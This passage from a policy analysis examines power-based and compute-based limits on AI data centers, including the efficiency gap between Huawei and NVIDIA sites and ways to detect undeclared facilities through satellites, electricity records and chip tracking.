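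By the usual estimates, better algorithms weaken a fixed power limit more than better chips do. A factor of 3 a year from algorithms outweighs even the 86 percent gain from the fastest formats. Switching the limit from megawatts to operations per second therefore removes only the smaller part of the erosion, though that part is the easiest to measure.

### Opposite errors

Suppose that in 2022 one country had limited each site to 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and another had limited each site to 170 megawatts. Both limits would have allowed the same maximum number of H100s per site.

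By 2026 the two countries' limits would be far apart. With Rubin chips, the first country's limit would apply to a site of 63 megawatts, and after another five years of 40 percent annual efficiency gains, it would apply to one of about 12. It would then cover owners whose sites were never among the largest. The second country's limit would still apply only to sites of 170 megawatts or more, but a site just below that size using Rubin chips could perform 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit and more than 2 × 10^21 in 4-bit.

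The first country's limit still works if the aim was to prevent anyone from having the capability of the 170-megawatt site, but not if the aim was to monitor the industry's few leaders. The second country's limit no longer prevents anyone from having that capability, but it can still be used to identify the leaders as long as they keep building larger campuses.

An outdated power limit is politically harder to correct than an outdated limit on computing capacity. Owners newly caught by a capacity limit have a reason to complain, and officials learn from the complaints that the number is out of date. Nobody complains when a power limit has become too generous, so officials would have to notice the problem in the data and then lower the limit for owners who had planned around it.

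### A megawatt in Inner Mongolia and a megawatt in Tennessee

Chip efficiency varies between countries as well as over time, so a common power limit would be unequal from the start. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the clearest example. American export controls prevent Huawei from buying NVIDIA's best chips or using the most advanced manufacturing, but China has plenty of electricity.

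*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. The site is probably one of the largest AI sites in China, but has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
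|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

The gap in total computing capacity is the product of the gaps in power and in capacity per megawatt, and most of it comes from power. If Huawei had 946 megawatts of its own chips at Horinger, the site would have about 40 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If the site stayed at 170 megawatts but used Blackwells, it would have 18 percent.

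The relevant figure for a power limit is the 2.5-fold gap in efficiency. Counting its share of the other equipment, a Blackwell chip uses about 40 percent more power than an Ascend at Horinger but does more than three times as much work. Manufacturing explains part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's.

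Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, because they had to infer both the power and the chips from outside. But published specifications show a similar efficiency gap. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that a 384-chip Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwells draws 145. The Huawei system is faster in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's does 2.3 times as much computation per watt.

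A treaty that capped every site at 100 megawatts of IT power would allow about 118,000 H100-equivalents in a Blackwell site and 48,000 in one like Horinger. China would need a cap of almost 250 megawatts to get the same computing capacity. It would therefore have good reason to insist on a limit in operations per second, which it could reach by using more of its cheap electricity. The United States would have equally good reason to prefer a limit in megawatts.

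The inequality looks likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, so its efficiency would fall to about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Huawei plans to fill the next building with its Ascend 950, which has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three quarters. Many 910Cs reportedly contained dies made by TSMC, and Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 to get enough working ones from SMIC's factories. The assumption that g is positive is safe for NVIDIA's customers, but it may be wrong for some of China's largest sites over the next two years.

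Computing capacity per megawatt also varies within the United States. The Amazon campus at New Carlisle, the largest site by power, uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, about 790 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 36 percent more computing capacity and uses 9 percent less power. A power cap would reward the owner with the more efficient chips, an incentive better suited to saving energy than to limiting AI.

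### Limits that fall over time

Lawmakers could offset gains in chip efficiency by lowering the power limit on a fixed schedule. If they assumed that efficiency would rise 40 percent a year, the limit would fall by about 29 percent a year.

Even an inaccurate schedule can be better than a fixed limit. If efficiency rose by 56 percent a year, the permitted speed after five years would be 1.7 times the intended level, compared with 9.2 times under a fixed limit. If efficiency rose by only 28 percent a year, the permitted speed would be about a third below the intended level. With a schedule, builders would also know years ahead what they will be allowed to run, which they need to know before they sign contracts for land and a grid connection.

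A falling power limit is hard to apply to existing sites. An owner who filled a 10-megawatt site with H100s would have to switch off nearly three quarters of them after four years, even though the site had become no faster. Letting each site keep the limit that applied when its chips were installed would avoid this, but inspectors would then need to know whether the owner had since replaced the chips, which a power meter can't show. Finding out would require site visits or a record of chip sales, and the main attraction of a power limit is that it makes both unnecessary.

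The alternative is to fix a computing speed and let the power limit follow the most efficient chip on sale. Each year an official body would divide the permitted speed by that chip's efficiency and publish the result in megawatts, so the rule would not depend on a forecast. If the limit had started at 10 megawatts with H100s, it would have fallen to 3.7 megawatts with Rubin if efficiency were measured at 16-bit precision, or 1.7 at 8-bit. A schedule that assumed efficiency would grow 40 percent a year would have reached 2.6 megawatts over the same four years, about midway between the two.

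As that comparison shows, much would depend on which number format the official body chose and whether it trusted a manufacturer's preliminary data sheet. Counting only chips "on sale" would also miss those that some of the largest companies design for their own use. When Epoch AI compared chips in 2024, the most efficient was Meta's MTIA, which Meta made for its own data centers and which performed up to 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second per watt. A limit based on the H100, the most efficient chip an outsider could buy, would have let Meta run 50 percent more computing than intended.

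An index based on the best chip would also restrict China the most. Colossus 2 needs about 69 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents. If that were the power limit for a cap of 81,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei would have to shut down 60 percent of Horinger, even though the site would have exactly the permitted computing speed. Negotiators could give China a separate index based on Huawei's chips, but a Chinese owner who managed to fill such a site with NVIDIA chips would then have two and a half times the permitted computing. This would tempt owners to smuggle chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

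The schedule seems the better of the two for a national law, provided that someone corrects it every two or three years. The corrections could be based on data from sites that companies have built. For example, SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing gives the number of chips in Colossus 2 and the megawatts they use, and those figures are harder to dispute than a data sheet. In an agreement between rival governments, neither version is very attractive, because each revision would reopen the question of whose chips count.

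Repeatedly lowering the limit would eventually bring it down to the power use of ordinary commercial buildings, many of which draw 500 kilowatts. That is also the size at which the EU starts to require reports. A 10-megawatt limit lowered to match gains in chip efficiency would reach 500 kilowatts after about nine years. If lawmakers also lowered it to account for better algorithms, at a combined factor of 4.2 a year, it would reach that level in just over two years.

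## Finding undeclared facilities by their size and power use

The owner of a forbidden site won't register it, so officials have to find it some other way. A 100-megawatt site is fairly easy to detect, but a few racks are almost impossible to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the dividing line at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which they equate with 10 megawatts. They think governments could monitor known chips and track newly made ones even under a very low limit, but they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls.

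### What satellites can see

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment is the best clue in a satellite image. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The site's computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, the size of a supermarket. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A row of tall cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore odd enough to investigate.

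A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about 1 megawatt and is typically cooled by air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container. Drones and planes take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of the building.

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to 10^24 operations |
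|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 23 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 7.7 months |

The last column is calculated for 16-bit numbers and chips that run at half of full speed. At that rate, the equipment in one container could take less than eight months to pass the total amount of computation at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, so small sites matter under a strict treaty.

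The evidence for a limit at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes mainly from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But a program that can find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10, and the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center, which would determine how many unnecessary visits inspectors had to make. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

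Some much larger sites are also hard to recognize. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Its searches also usually start with a tip. For example, the researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then looked through images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. Inspectors looking for a secret site would have no announcement to start from, so they would have to search whole countries without knowing what the building looks like.

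### How many sites there are to check

In the best-known worldwide count, *Compute at Scale* (2023), Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centers had more than 10 megawatts. They thought the true number was probably higher, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on those that companies run for themselves. There doesn't seem to be a newer count at the same threshold, but other figures also suggest that theirs is low. Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, though some may be below 10 megawatts. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a list of more than 500 planned sites in the United States, many of them registered to obscure holding companies.

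A serious inspectorate could manage a couple of thousand buildings, but the list gets much longer below 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and their count excludes other kinds of buildings that look like data centers.

Epoch AI's catalog of large AI sites shows roughly how much a small team can find when owners aren't hiding them. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that sites below 100 megawatts could add up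 to a lot of computing capacity.

### Electricity records

A utility can measure how much power a building uses at night, which a satellite can't. Most commercial buildings use far less power at night than during the day, but AI data centers run around the clock, so their load is high and nearly constant.

Many other customers also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses among those that could be mistaken for a 10-megawatt AI site. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they are also buildings full of hot processors. The 137 American mines in the US government's count average 75 megawatts, and the largest reach 500. Customers similar to a 1-megawatt AI site include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A 100-kilowatt site would be similar in size to millions of commercial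 customers in the United States.

A thermal image can show that a building is running at full power, but not whether the machines inside are training an AI model. SatVu (2025), a company that photographs heat from space, published an image showing the cooling systems and substations of a working data center in Rockdale, Texas, but the owner is a bitcoin mining company.

A building's appearance from above and its power use are each weak clues, but they can be useful together. Power records may show that an apparent warehouse draws far too much electricity for one, and overhead images may show that a customer with a suspicious load runs a smelter. A national regulator can order its own utilities to hand over records, but a rival government can't. The rival can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs access to the other country's airspace to use drones or planes.

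Deliberate concealment weakens all of these signals. An owner who generates power on site doesn't appear in the utility's records as a large customer, and on-site generation alone no longer looks suspicious, because developers of some of the biggest legitimate campuses also plan to use it. In the United States, Epoch AI can often identify such sites from the air-quality permits that gas turbines require, but not every local government publishes them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They add that what concealment could achieve is very uncertain and needs more study.

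### Traced and untraced chips

Officials can also find facilities by tracking where chips go. This method depends much less on the size of the site, because every advanced chip passes through the same few suppliers. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC fabricates and packages nearly all of the leading chips. If tracking failed completely, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

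Chips are already easier to trace than buildings. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Koopmanschap and Barten report, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, or 78 percent. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI didn't identify individually, and 3.36 million to "other" owners. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents instead of individual chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* gives 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of the world total, which fits a total of 20 million. An inspector looking for a million missing H100-equivalents might have to find 3 million old A100s or only 110,000 Rubins.)

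Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips without tracking them by serial number. NVIDIA tells investors that its five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending figures. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to Google and Amazon. It puts the rest in an "other" group, which includes known companies such as Tesla as well as unknown buyers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that a mistake with Oracle's chips had inflated this group by around a million. A regulator with the sellers' invoices could make much more accurate estimates.

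Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could trace most of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is reasonable for a private company but too low for a government, which could cheat by taking over chips that a well-known company had bought openly. Officials can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location. When the catalog covered about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, at least 12.7 million had a known owner but no address in the catalog.

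Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's stock, but would fill six clusters at the 2023 US reporting threshold. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, partly because tax authorities catch a similar share of evasion.

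Some of the evidence came from comparing two records of the same goods. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The allegation that the missing chips went to China is unproven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also notes that in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

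These losses happened without a registry of individual chips. If buyers had to account for each serial number, fewer chips would probably disappear. But even with a registry, a smaller limit would be easier to evade, as it is with satellite searches. Someone can steal 100 chips from a truck, but getting 100,000 requires corrupting a large part of the supply chain.

### When a falling limit reaches 10 megawatts

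A power limit has to fall each year if it is to keep allowing the same amount of computing, so it eventually reaches sites that outsiders can't find. If the limit starts at P₀ megawatts and has to shrink by a factor r each year, it reaches 10 megawatts after

years = ln(P₀ ÷ 10) ÷ ln(r)

For a limit of 100 megawatts and chips that become 40 percent more efficient each year, a rate that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives, the answer is 2.303 ÷ 0.336, or 6.8 years. If the limit also has to compensate for algorithms that need a third as much computing each year as the year before, r is 4.2 and the answer is 1.6 years. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that algorithms improve more slowly, only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same, which gives 2.9 years.

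| Starting limit | Chips only | Chips, and algorithms at 1.6 times a year | Chips, and algorithms at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 13.7 years | 5.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 MW | 6.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 50 MW (New York's order) | 4.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 20 MW (federal moratorium bill) | 2.1 years | 10 months | 6 months |

Starting with a higher limit gains little time. A limit of one gigawatt, the size of the largest sites operating in 2026, would still fall to 10 megawatts in just over three years if algorithms improved at the faster rate.

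Better detection wouldn't gain regulators much time either. If analysts learned to recognize 3-megawatt sites, regulators would have another 3.6 years in the first column but only 10 months in the last.

Limits on computing speed have the same problem, since officials still have to find the building. Under a limit of 10^20 operations per second in 4-bit, a site with Rubin chips exactly at the limit needs only 7 megawatts, which is already too small to find reliably. If the limit is measured in 8-bit, the site needs 14 megawatts, and about one more year of 40 percent efficiency gains would bring that down to 10. Most of the treaty proposals set even lower limits. Miotti's cap of 10^19 corresponds to about 6 megawatts of Rubins in 16-bit, and a limit of 16 H100s corresponds to only about 27 kilowatts.

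The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents will soon be out of date, because satellites detect a site's heat and newer chips do more computing for the same power. A 10-megawatt site holds about 5,900 H100s. With Blackwell chips, the same site has the capacity of nearly 10,000 H100s, which matches Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, and with Rubin chips about 35,000, measured at 8-bit precision. So even if detection gets no worse, the computing capacity of the largest cluster that could escape it has grown sixfold in about four years.

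### What regulators can do with smaller sites

Officials could lower the limit below 10 megawatts, but it would then mainly restrict owners who obey the law. That may be acceptable within one country, because an employee or competitor may report a company that doesn't declare its site.

Screening electricity customers for sites of this size would be slow. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with a steady load of about a megawatt, and five of them are hidden AI sites. A method that recognizes 90 percent of AI sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of other buildings would list about 504 addresses, including four or five of the hidden sites. Inspectors could check that many in a year. At 100 kilowatts, with perhaps a million similar buildings, the list would have about 50,000 addresses, too many to check.

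It makes more sense to start from purchases. Sellers can report large orders, and officials can check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. NVIDIA already does something similar. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA staff carried out an inspection because of the size of a $120 million order, which a broker in China had arranged for an electrical appliance company. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in its list of alleged smuggling, so an inspection is no guarantee against it. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers also need many other specialized components, and that the suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites.

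People who work at an undeclared site can also report it, however much power it uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that whistleblower programs have helped uncover misconduct in other sensitive industries. Such programs would probably work less well for small sites, which need fewer staff.

The most useful addition to an agreement between rival governments would be a right to inspect suspect buildings at short notice. A satellite image, purchase record or informant could then justify a visit without proving a violation on its own. Inspectors would still need a reason to suspect one building among thousands, and they might never get one for a site with a small, loyal staff and a few hundred chips bought before the agreement.
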